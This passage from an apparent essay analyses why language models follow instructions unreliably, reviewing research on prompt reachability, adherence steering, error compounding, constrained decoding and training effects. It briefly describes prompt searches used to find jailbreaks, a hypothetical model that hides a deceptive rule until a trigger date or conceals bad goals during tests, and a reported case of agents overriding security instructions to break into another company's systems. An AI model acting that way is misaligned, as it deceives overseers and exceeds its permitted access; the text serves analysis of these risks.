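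Stability is harder to reduce to one number. A simple approach is to compare specificity across backgrounds. If the model always follows the language request in short conversations but only 90% of the time in long ones, specificity falls from 1 bit to 0.53. Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, proposes two measures of invariance, a notion close to stability. He adds that information theory doesn't suit quantitative effects. Mutual information treats word counts as labels, so it doesn't distinguish a model that misses a word limit by one word from one that misses it by 500.

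### Which outputs some prompt can reach

In control theory, the branch of engineering behind cruise control and autopilots, the strength of control depends on which states of a machine an input could bring about. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *What's the Magic Word?* to three language models, now old, with 7 to 40 billion weights. For a given piece of text, the reachable set contains every output that some added prompt would make the model produce.

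One experiment took snippets of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token. A search program looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the target the most probable continuation when placed before the snippet. For prompts of four tokens or more, the program used the network's weights to work out which token swaps were likely to help.

On 5,000 snippets, the program succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia. This is a fairly easy test, since a good model often gives the true next token a high probability anyway. When the target was one of the model's 75 most probable tokens, the program succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most to the least probable, it succeeded 46% of the time in the one model for which Bhargava and colleagues highlight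 the result. Among the targets it reached, improbable tokens didn't need noticeably longer prompts than probable ones. Adding four or fewer tokens was enough to make some of the least probable tokens the most probable.

These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't show that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what prompts can control in a single attention layer (attention is the operation that lets one token's activations affect another's). The fixed text can push the layer's output away from the target, and each added token can offset only a limited amount of that push. If the push is more than k tokens can offset, no prompt of k tokens will reach the target. The proof doesn't extend to a whole network.

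Bhargava and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that chance played no part in the output. At higher temperatures nearly any string of tokens has some tiny probability, so almost everything is trivially reachable. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, therefore count a sentence as reachable only if its probability is at least a threshold θ. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes that sentence almost certain (θ close to 1). They define a meaningful sentence as one that somebody could compose from pieces of text found on the internet.

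Few exact sentences can meet such a high threshold when the program samples at random. If each of a sentence's 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.12. Soatto and colleagues also consider meanings, which they define as classes of equivalent sentences. A meaning can be almost certain even if each way of expressing it is improbable. Similarly, an instruction to answer in French can be reliable even if nobody could predict the exact words of the answer.

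"Taming AI Bots" concludes that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings, but the conclusion depends heavily on the postulate that every meaningful output can be produced by some input. The paper says that checking this by exhaustive search would be impossible in practice. Its result is better read as an account of what would have to be true for chatbots to be controllable.

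### GenCtrl

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, January 2026) introduces a toolkit that estimates what people can get from a model with a chosen kind of request. It divides a conversation into an opening, the user's requests, the model's answers, and a score that a program gives each answer for a property such as length. A score is reachable from an opening if some series of requests produces it. A set of scores is fully controllable if users can reach every score in the set from every opening. The toolkit uses a looser standard, which counts a score if users can reach it from at least a share 1 − α of openings.

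In one illustration, a conversation has four possible openings, including "Hi" and "Hello", and the user asks for a sentence of 1 to 10 words. If lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 8 words are each reachable from three of the four openings, those four lengths are controllable with α = 0.25.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw an opening at random.
2. Draw requests at random, run the conversation from that opening each time, and record the scores of the final answers. These scores, give or take a chosen margin, are the estimated reachable set.
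3. Repeat with more openings, and keep only the values that appear in every reachable set.

The theory gives the number of runs needed. Suppose the scores fall into N bins, and we care only about bins that random requests hit with a probability of at least p. The probability that m runs all miss a particular bin is at most (1 − p)^m, so the probability of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below δ requires

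m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

The theorem also requires at least N runs. With 10 bins and p and δ both set to 0.05, 104 runs are enough for one opening.

A similar argument gives the number of openings. A value that fewer than 90% of openings can reach is unlikely to be reachable from all of 64 openings, since 0.9⁶⁴ is about 0.001. The errors from the separate reachable sets add up, so each set must be more than 95% certain for the final answer to be 95% certain. With α = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05 for values wrongly included, one suitable choice is 64 openings with 198 runs each, or 12,672 conversations. The method requires no knowledge of the network, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

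The guarantee limits only how much the estimate wrongly includes. It doesn't seem to support Cheng and colleagues' further claim that the estimate leaves nothing out. In their own illustration, a test that drew all four openings could eliminate every length, because each length is missing from one of them. Likewise, a value that can't be reached from 5% of openings has about a 4% chance of remaining in the estimate after a test of 64 openings, although it meets the 90% standard. A finding that users can control some property is therefore more reliable than a finding that they can't.

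In their main language task, Cheng and colleagues tested how well three models with 3 or 4 billion weights could control the formality of a story over five turns. The user asked for a story with a specific formality score between 0 and 1, and a separate network scored the result. If the score didn't match the request, the next message said whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores.

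Without examples in the first message, none of the models became fully controllable, and all three leaned toward formal writing. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every level of formality by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Feedback helped less than one might expect, and models often overshot the requested level even though the message included the exact size of their error. For Qwen and Gemma, five examples with no feedback worked better than five turns of feedback with no examples, while the opposite was true of SmolLM3.

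A model that can produce every level of formality does not always produce the one requested. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B both had perfect coverage, but Qwen3-4B came closer to the requested levels, with a median error of 0.09. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion weights, still missed by about 0.25 on average when it was given no examples, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random.

Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked to produce an even or odd number or a string of 1 to 10 characters, so the same model can give precise control over one property and poor control over another. The main results used a temperature of zero, so randomness in sampling can't explain them, and the general pattern was the same with random sampling. Image generators did worse. When asked for 0 to 20 objects, the best one was typically off by 3.5 objects, and control over an object's position was even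 worse.

The models were small, and the results hold only for the requests, openings and scoring programs that Cheng and colleagues chose. Some of the failures may also come from an unclear request, because "formality 0.3" has no everyday meaning and a prompt without examples doesn't explain how the scoring network uses the scale.

### An odd string and a plain request

Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input does lead to stories at both ends of the formality scale. The models could produce such stories, but asking for them by number often didn't work. In symbols, an output y is reachable if

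P(y | do(u)) ≥ θ for *some* prompt u

whereas a model that follows instructions satisfies

P(y | do(a request for y)) ≥ θ

The second condition implies the first, but the reverse isn't true, because a prompt that produces a given output can exist without the user knowing what it is.

Bhargava and colleagues chose the exact token they wanted the model to write, then searched for a string that would produce it. A user who wants to know the capital of Mongolia can't search for a string that makes the model write "Ulaanbaatar" unless she already knows the answer. They also searched for a separate string for each snippet of text, and a string that works in front of one snippet may do nothing in front of another. A plain request needs no search, and people expect it to be stable in Woodward's sense, that is, to work in conversations nobody has tested.

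A large reachable set can reduce a developer's control when someone else chooses the prompt. If her standing instruction forbids something, she wants no later user message to make the model produce it. Bhargava and colleagues note that other researchers had used the same kind of search to find "jailbreaks", strings that make a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Soatto and colleagues similarly conclude from their analysis that a skilled adversary could steer a controllable chatbot anywhere unless the designer adds safeguards.

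### How often models follow plain requests

IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using a particular format or language or including certain words. Most published scores show only how often a model complies when the instructions are present. *DIAL* (2026), a paper from October 2026 by researchers in Singapore and at MIT, also gives the rate without them, which makes it possible to calculate how much the instructions add. The scores are the percentage of prompts on which the model satisfied every instruction:

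| Model | Without instructions | With instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2 | 72.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | 73.6 | 63.8 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.0 | 61.7 | 51.7 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 9.8 | 83.4 | 73.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 8.5 | 53.4 | 44.9 |

These effects are large by almost any standard, but even a rise from 10% to 73% may be useless to a developer whose software breaks whenever an answer isn't in the right format. The models tested have 1.2 to 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the smallest model tested scored highest.

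Prompts with several instructions are harder to pass under this scoring, because a model fails the prompt if it misses any one of them. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow both of two instructions 81% of the time, all of three 73% and all of ten 35%. Failures may cluster on difficult prompts, and the pass rate would then fall more slowly as instructions are added.

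When two instructions conflict, no answer can satisfy both, so we need a different measure, such as how often the model follows the developer's instruction. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always obeyed the developer's instructions when they were given alone, but followed them in only 10% of conflicts with the user's. A conflicting instruction is a background condition, so the developer's instructions were strong causes with very low stability.

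### Turning an instruction up or down

"Keep it short" doesn't say how short. *DIAL* describes a way to set how strongly an instruction acts, separately from what it says. It builds on an older technique, classifier-free guidance, which calculates the next-token probabilities with the instruction (π₁) and without it (π₀) and combines them:

π(token) ∝ π₀(token)^(1 − α) × π₁(token)^α

The number α is the adherence level. At α = 0 the instruction has no effect, and at α = 1 it has its normal effect. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the effect, and values above 1 exaggerate it.

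Suppose the instruction "write like Shakespeare" raises the probability that an answer begins with "Hark" from 0.1 to 0.5. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1. At α = 0.5 the combined odds are 1:3, a probability of 0.25. At α = 2 they are 9:1, a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 from the instruction alone.

This requires running the network twice for every token. To avoid that, DIAL trains a small additional network, called an adapter, to imitate the combined probabilities in a single run. The adapter receives the instruction and the chosen level and adjusts the model's activations at one layer, without changing the model's weights. Unlike ordinary activation steering, it calculates a separate direction and threshold for each token, and moves the activations only if they fall short of the threshold. DIAL trains the adapter at levels from 0.5 to 2, on text the model writes while the adapter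 is steering it.

The researchers tested the adapter on Gemma-2-9B with 100 concepts it hadn't seen in training. Other language models scored how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. As the adapter's level went from 0.5 to 2, the average score rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42. Answers produced with the written instruction alone averaged 1.29. Stating a level from 0 to 2 in the prompt, and asking the model to follow the instruction to that degree, did not give the same fine control.

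With personas such as being humorous, the same model scored 12 out of 100 without any instruction and 92.5 with the written instruction. With the adapter, it scored 76.4 at level 1 and 91.4 at level 2. Level 1 is meant to reproduce the effect of the written instruction, but it fell short here and by more on IFEval, where Gemma scored 44.4% with the adapter at level 1 and 72.8% with the instructions in the prompt.

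The adapter does better as a supplement to the written instruction. Adding it at level 1 improved five of the six models on IFEval, including Gemma (from 72.8% to 76.9%) and Ministral (from 53.4% to 65.1%), while Qwen slipped from 72.3% to 71.9%. Higher levels don't always help. Llama rose from 73.6% to 78.0% at level 0.5 but dropped to 71.2% at level 2. Strong settings can also make answers less coherent.

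The adapter can even have opposite effects on instructions in the same prompt. For Qwen at level 2, it improved compliance with instructions about particular words or positions but worsened compliance with instructions about the whole answer, such as its length. Using a single level for a prompt with both kinds of instruction would then strengthen one request and weaken another.

The level is also only a relative scale. A user who sets it to 1.3 doesn't know how many words she will get, so she still has to try several levels and choose one. The level she chooses may not work for the next question.

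### Splitting up the failures

When an instruction works only some of the time, it helps to know what the successes and failures depend on. Suppose people express the same instruction in three wordings, equally often, and the model obeys them 99%, 95% and 55% of the time. Overall it obeys 83% of the time. If we score obedience as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the score is 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.141. A standard formula divides this into two parts:

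total variance = average variance within each wording + variance between the wordings' averages

If the model obeys a wording with probability q, the variance within that wording is q(1 − q). For the three wordings, this variance is 0.0099, 0.0475 and 0.2475, which average 0.102. The wordings' obedience rates differ from the overall average of 0.83 by 0.16, 0.12 and −0.28, and the squares of these differences average 0.039. So about 72% of the variance is within wordings and 28% is between them.

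Wording is more than a minor problem, because the failure rate would fall from 17% to 1% if everyone switched to the best wording. The worst wording accounts for 45 of every 51 failures and most of the variance within wordings, so abandoning it would remove that variance too. The split of variance between and within wordings describes where the variation lies with the wordings people use now, which can be very different from how much changing the wording would achieve.

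The variance within a wording comes from both random sampling and differences between questions. An experimenter can separate the two by running each question many times. Suppose the model follows the worst wording 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the other half, for an average of 55%. The total variance within that wording is then 0.2475, of which 0.125 comes from random sampling and 0.1225 from differences between questions.

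Lowering the temperature to nearly zero would remove the part due to chance but wouldn't necessarily make the instruction more reliable. If following the instruction depends on a single token, such as the first word of a French answer, the instruction would always work on the easier half of the questions and never on the harder half, so the overall rate would fall from 55% to 50%.

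## The case that the unreliability belongs to the causal relation

A network with random weights writes gibberish whatever the prompt contains. Training creates the causal relation between the instruction "answer in French" and a French answer, so in one sense training is responsible for every weakness of that relation. Anyone who blames the relation instead must mean that the failures would remain even under the best possible training for this kind of system.

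There are three reasons to think the unreliability belongs to the causal relation. The program picks tokens at random. The effect of any words depends on the rest of the prompt, which could be almost anything. And developers train on a finite number of examples, but people use the model in cases that no example covered. Random sampling would cause some failures even with ideal weights. The argument from finite training is about whether anyone could find such weights and know they had found them.

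### How errors add up

The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because exp(z/T) is positive for every score z and temperature T. Under standard sampling, any token can follow any prompt, so an English word can follow a request for French. Training can make this less probable but can't rule it out.

Small risks add up over a long answer. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, the mistakes are independent, and one mistake spoils the answer. The chance that 1,000 tokens contain no mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 tokens it is about 1 in 22,000. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is the best-known proponent of this argument. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he gave the general formula (1 − e)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors", and said of language models, "They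 are not controllable."

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version of the argument that doesn't require independence. He assumes that while an answer is still acceptable, each new token has a probability of at least ε of making it unacceptable, and that later tokens never repair the damage. The probability that an answer of L tokens is acceptable is then at most exp(−εL), which is again 37% when ε is 0.001 and L is 1,000. Rebutting this version therefore requires showing that the risk isn't always this high, or that models can repair their mistakes.

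Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that most tokens carry almost no risk of error, because grammar and the preceding text largely determine them. In their view, the risk lies in a few key tokens, such as those in factual claims and logical connectives. They cite an estimate that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context.

Concentrating the risk doesn't reduce it, though. If mistakes could occur only at 90 key tokens in a 1,000-token answer, and each had a 1.1% chance of being wrong, the answer would still be free of mistakes only 37% of the time. Long answers would be more reliable if the number of key tokens grew more slowly than the answer. A 10,000-token answer with the same 90 key tokens would also be free of mistakes 37% of the time, instead of 1 time in 22,000. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number does grow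 more slowly, but they say they haven't fitted their model to data. Also, if key tokens stayed at 9% of the answer, the 10,000-token answer would have 900 of them.

A better reply is that models can repair their mistakes. If a model later corrected 99% of them, only one token in 100,000 would introduce a lasting mistake, and 99% of 1,000-token answers would have none. Another kind of repair is to sample several answers and take the most common. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this method on a set of grade-school math problems. The method works when the mistakes differ between samples, but not when the model lacks a fact and gets it wrong every time.

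Errors that aren't independent can also be worse than independent ones. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured errors in generated text and concluded that they do accumulate. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, the best model that answered without written reasoning was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 more than half of its runs contained a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, half the runs would have lasted 69 turns without a mistake. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites research in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover.

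Sinha and colleagues also gave models many numbers to add in a single turn, and written reasoning made a very large difference to how long a sum they could get right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six steps without it, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it. If GPT-5's error rate were constant and it never corrected a mistake, that would be about one error in 10,000 steps. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ might still describe such a model, but e would be so small that it would rarely matter in an ordinary conversation. Sinha and colleagues call their results observations about current models, not inherent properties of the architecture.

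Random sampling also cannot explain failures at a temperature of zero, such as the trouble small models had in producing a requested level of formality.

### Making some errors impossible

A developer can also give a token a probability of exactly zero. This technique is called constrained decoding, and it works when the rules for an acceptable output are precise enough for a program to check. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) sets out the procedure, which the program repeats for every token:

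1. Work out from the text so far which tokens could come next without breaking the rules.
2. Run the network to get a score for every token.
3. Remove the forbidden tokens, for example by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes exp(z/T) zero.
4. Draw one of the remaining tokens and add it to the text.

Suppose an app needs a person's age as a number, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "42", 0.2 to "7" and 0.2 to "unknown". The program removes "unknown", and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The output can't contain a word where the format requires a number, no matter how long the output is.

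The guarantee fails if the program runs out of time before it completes a valid output. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025), which extends the technique to models that don't write from left to right, guarantees valid completions only "up to timeouts". Several studies have also attributed worse answers to constrained decoding. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that it does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same, so the worse answers would come from changes to the prompt or the format.

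More seriously, the technique controls only what the rules describe. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an answer in valid JSON, a standard data format, can still be false. Majumdar adds that a program can check brackets and data types in unfinished code, but whether a word suits a poem may depend on lines that haven't been written yet. He therefore expects constrained decoding to help with code but not at all with creative writing.

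In the causal model of a chatbot, constrained decoding replaces the rule that determines the probabilities, rather than acting as a stronger instruction. If the program enforces JSON, the output will be JSON whether or not the prompt asks for it. The developer gains reliable control over the format by removing the prompt's effect on it.

### Words in an open-ended context

"Be concise" should produce one line when someone asks for a train time and perhaps a page when they ask about a contract. A model that responded to the instruction the same way everywhere would often give answers of the wrong length, so training can't and shouldn't remove the influence of context. But the context can be any text, so nobody can check in advance that its influence will always be right.

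Useful and harmful influences may also have the same source. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models add new errors to a history of errors because of the same tendency that lets them pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Some theorists go further and argue that no standing instruction can guarantee good behavior for every text that might follow it.

A study from June 2026 shows how large the influence of context can be. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models data from which it would be wrong to infer a cause. In one case, a firm's employees had spent 40% less time writing reports since it adopted AI, but it had changed its workflow at the same time. A response showed "causal caution" if it named a specific reason for doubt, such as a confounder or the lack of a comparison group. Each model responded ten times to each of six cases,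 once with an academic framing and once with a request for management advice:

| Model | Cautious, academic framing | Cautious, practical framing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% |

Okumura varied the framing and kept the data the same, so the framing as a whole caused the difference. It is less clear which part of the framing was responsible. The academic prompt asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the practical one did not, so the table partly compares models that were told to think about causes with models that were not. That instruction worked extremely well. Testing whether its effect is unstable would require adding the same sentence to the practical prompts.

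Okumura came close to doing this in a second experiment. After the models had given their practical advice, he asked them to reconsider it "from the perspective of causal relationships". The share of cautious responses rose to 73.3% for Gemini and to between 93.3% and 100% for the other models. This suggests that the models could recognize the problem all along. But they now had their first answers in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the request would have had at the start.

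Results also varied across the practical prompts. Of the 35 cautious responses to them, 34 were to the case about report writing, where the user asked how the company should judge the matter. The other five cases asked for things like a way to explain a proposal to management, and only 1 of their 200 responses was cautious. Okumura noticed this pattern afterward, and because only one case asked an open question, he couldn't separate the effect of the question's form from that of its subject.

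All six cases were about companies adopting AI, and all the prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every response, including its own, although Okumura agreed with 90% of the 50 scores he checked. He attributes the loss of caution to training that rewards helpfulness, but he didn't vary the training, so the study can't show whether better training would prevent it.

There was also no human comparison group. A consultant preparing slides for a board meeting might leave out the confounders too. People routinely adjust what they say to the context, and they are often right to. A doctor describes the same trial differently to a colleague and to a frightened patient, which doesn't mean that her training failed or that questions have no reliable effect on her. In Okumura's cases the models do seem to have made the wrong adjustment, because a manager about to spend money needs the warning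 at least as much as a scholar does. Even if they did, the problem is how they responded to the context, and it doesn't follow that every system that responds to context must get this wrong.

Sometimes the context that matters isn't in the prompt at all. Majumdar builds a general limit on this. Let X be the prompt and Y the output that the person wanted. He defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

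R\* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the prompt removes. Suppose half the people who ask for "a short poem" want it to rhyme and half don't. There is one bit of uncertainty about rhyme, and the prompt removes none of it, so the ceiling for this feature is 0. Any model will disappoint half of these users, no matter how good its training. If they say whether they want rhyme, the ceiling rises to 1.

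More context can close this kind of gap, but Majumdar thinks part of it is permanent in tasks like creative writing, where the right answer depends on taste. He points out that the best scores on most writing benchmarks have stopped improving well below the maximum, while the math scores that have stopped improving are nearly perfect.

Even the best training would certainly not eliminate these failures. But they hardly count against the causal relation, since the prompt controls the output as well as its contents allow, and a human poet would have the same trouble with the request. This limit also does not matter when the instruction itself settles what counts as success. "Answer in French" clearly specifies the language, even though thousands of answers would satisfy it. Majumdar treats code the same way, counting all programs that pass the tests as equivalent.

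### Finite training and new cases

Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good on a finite set of examples. Many settings of the weights could achieve this and still produce different outputs in other cases. The rules y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), for example, give the same results for 1, 2 and 3, but for 4 they give 4 and 10. An example from real training is the cheese preferences, which could reflect either thrift or a liking for American things.

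In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, January 2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan uses this to argue that nobody can ever know whether a model is safe. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to do so until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Everything the model did before that date would fit both rules. The date has passed, but the argument also works with a later one. For every rule that produces good behavior, infinitely many others would have produced the same behavior so far but differ later. Arvan thinks research on the network's internal states doesn't help, because that evidence also comes from a limited number of situations.

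The argument comes from Nelson Goodman's riddle about the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, and the riddle is why we expect the next one to be green.

If this argument shows that controlling language models is impossible, it shows the same about bridges and medicines, since any finite set of tests on a bridge is compatible with its later collapse. A contributor to the forum discussion *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* anticipates this reply. He says we can safely prefer the simplest rule for gravity, but a learning algorithm can have complex unintended consequences, so we can't assume that a model has learned the simplest rule. This worry is reasonable, and emergent misalignment is a good example of such a consequence.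 But it makes the question an empirical one about what training tends to produce, which the mere existence of infinitely many alternatives can't settle.

Arvan's pessimism also rests on the claim that models learn to reason strategically and that the best strategy for a model with bad goals is to hide them during tests. If so, passing a test would be weaker evidence about a model than about a bridge. This claim, too, is an empirical premise, separate from the logical argument.

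His example also leaves out the tests experimenters can run. A model gets the date only from its training, its prompt or the tools it can use, so an experimenter can write a later date into the prompt today and see whether the model starts to lie. The two rules fit everything observed before the date in his example equally well, but they predict different results for this test. But a trigger could be something nobody thinks of trying, and a model might be able to tell a false date from a true one. Arvan is also right that no test can put a model in real control of a country's infrastructure.

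A different reply is that control may not require knowing the rule. *Language Generation in the Limit* builds on a theorem by E. Mark Gold about a game in which an adversary lists the strings of an unknown language one at a time, and a player has to identify the language from a list of candidates. Gold proved that no method always succeeds, even for quite simple languages. The paper shows that if the player only has to produce new strings that belong to the language, there is a method that eventually stops making mistakes. For example, suppose the unknown set is the multiples of 2, of 4 or of 8. After seeing 8, 24 and 40, the player can't tell which set it is, but can safely answer 48 because it belongs to all three.

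This is encouraging, but the setting is very different from a chatbot's. The player may make mistakes for an unknown length of time before it stops, and its answers only have to belong to a language, which is a much weaker requirement than doing what somebody asked. The safe answers in the example also come from the smallest set, so a player that gives only safe answers may give less varied ones.

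Arvan's argument is about what we can know. By his standard, we could no more certify a model that would obey every instruction forever than one that would turn on its users. So the argument can't explain why instructions fail as often as they do. The more modest point, that finite training leaves some new cases open, predicts that some failures would survive even the best training, but not whether they would be common or extremely rare.

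### Why an unstable cause is still a cause

By Woodward's criterion, an instruction that works in only a few conversations is still a cause, and it can be a cause even if its average effect is zero. Suppose "explain simply" raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.7 on easy questions and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 on hard ones. If half of all questions are easy, the average effect is zero. Yet the instruction changes the probability of a correct answer on every question, and a developer who knew the pattern could raise accuracy by adding the instruction only to easy questions.

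Whether an instruction shortened one answer doesn't depend on what the same words did in other people's conversations, because those conversations can't change what happened in this one. Stability is therefore not part of what it means to be a cause.

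## The case that the unreliability comes from training

Language models follow written instructions far better than they did a few years ago. People who blame training for the remaining failures take this improvement as their main evidence. They think an instruction fails because developers rewarded the wrong thing or left something out of the training examples, and that fixing the training would fix the failure.

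### Ethical advice in 2021

Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues tested whether a sentence of advice could change a model's answers in *Ethical-Advice Taker* (2021). The model, RoBERTa, answered questions by picking a phrase from a paragraph. In one paragraph, an atheist man gets off a flight to visit a Buddhist man, and the question is who sneaked across the border illegally. The paragraph gives no evidence against either man, so a consistent preference for one reveals a stereotype.

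The researchers then added a sentence of advice to the paragraph. Advice against judging people by their religion should have made the model treat the two men equally. Advice endorsing the stereotype should have made it choose the stereotyped man, and advice about something unrelated, such as gender, should have changed nothing. RoBERTa failed all of these tests. The ethical advice didn't reduce its bias, and the largest version of T5, another model of the time, did no better.

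After training on a few thousand examples about religion, RoBERTa responded correctly to new advice about new people when the subject was still religion. Some of the improvement carried over to ethnicity, but almost none to gender. The model also struggled when it should have ignored the advice because the paragraph already answered the question.

By October 2026, a model with 1.2 billion weights could satisfy every instruction in 83% of the IFEval prompts. The largest T5 had 11 billion weights, so size can't be the main reason for the change. The comparison is loose because the tests differ and RoBERTa could only pick out phrases. But developers now train models on huge numbers of instructions, whereas RoBERTa had learned only to fill gaps in text and answer questions.

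### Rewards that ignore the instruction

Training can make a model less likely to follow an instruction even if nobody penalizes following it. Suppose a developer rewards a model only for correct answers to math problems, and some of the prompts also tell it not to use commas. Before training, half its answers to those prompts obey. 40% of the answers that obey are correct, compared with 60% of the rest. Correct answers without commas are therefore 20% of the total, and correct answers with commas are 30%. If training keeps only the correct answers, in their old proportions, obedience falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 40%.

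Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, looked for such losses in real models. They wrote 420 prompts that combined math problems with instructions a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or ending with a set phrase. They then trained copies of the same models in several ways to get better at math. The results for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights were:

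| Training | Prompts with every instruction followed | Average math score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The format reward was a small bonus for putting the reasoning between special markers. Although it was unrelated to the user's instructions, it restored most of the lost compliance in this model, but it barely helped two models that specialized in math. Compliance also fell in the three other models that Fu and colleagues trained, by at most nine prompts out of 420, which could be chance. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports a similar pattern on math problems with altered conditions, where the original models mostly did better than versions trained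 to reason with reinforcement learning.

Some of the loss may come from longer reasoning. When Fu and colleagues limited a small model to 1,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning, its compliance rose from 17% to 19%. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14%, though the model became much better at math. They also found that repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning, without further training, raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 44% to 59% but lowered its share of correct answers from 70% to 64%. Both explanations can account for this result. An instruction may inevitably lose influence as more text follows it, or training may never have rewarded the model for following distant instructions.

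If the reward causes the unreliability, rewarding compliance should help, even with kinds of instruction that weren't in the training. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. During training, a program checked each answer and rewarded the model for the instructions it had followed. A Tülu model with 8 billion weights improved from 81% to 92% on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction types included in the training. It also improved from about 25% to 45% on IFBench, a new benchmark of 58 types kept out of the training, such as writing two statements for every question in the answer.

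Also, the reward can teach only what the checker detects. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model on five kinds of instruction, using both code and a language model to check its answers. The model improved on most of the kinds of instruction in IFEval, including some it hadn't trained on. When trained without the language model's checks, it scored 59% instead of 72% on another benchmark, CFBench. Leaving out the code checks hardly affected the CFBench score but lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 76.2%.

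### Too little variety in the examples

Many models scored above 80% on the IFEval benchmark by July 2025, when Pyatkin and colleagues published a new one, IFBench. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning to follow its 25 kinds of instruction without learning to follow instructions in general. Overfitting cannot explain the whole gap, because they also deliberately made the new instructions challenging.

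Their training experiments are better evidence that variety matters. They trained models on prompts with up to six instructions each. Models trained with more instructions per prompt did better on both benchmarks, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three instructions and IFBench prompts at most two.

Performance also depended on the numbers in the training instructions. Models trained on one range and tested on another, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test, did consistently worse than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. So some failures that look like a lack of specificity, where a model handles one number correctly and another badly, reflect which numbers the model was trained on.

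### Whose instruction takes priority

An instruction can also fail because it conflicts with another one and training hasn't settled which the model should follow. Llama-3.1-8B's tendency to follow the user over the developer may be an example. Such failures can be serious. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026), some of the agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override their standing security instructions.

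OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions in what it calls an instruction hierarchy. Its own system messages come first, followed by the developer's messages, the user's messages, and the results of tools such as web searches. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of sets. Let B₀ be all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions from source i, counting down from the top. Then

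Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains any answers, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it doesn't

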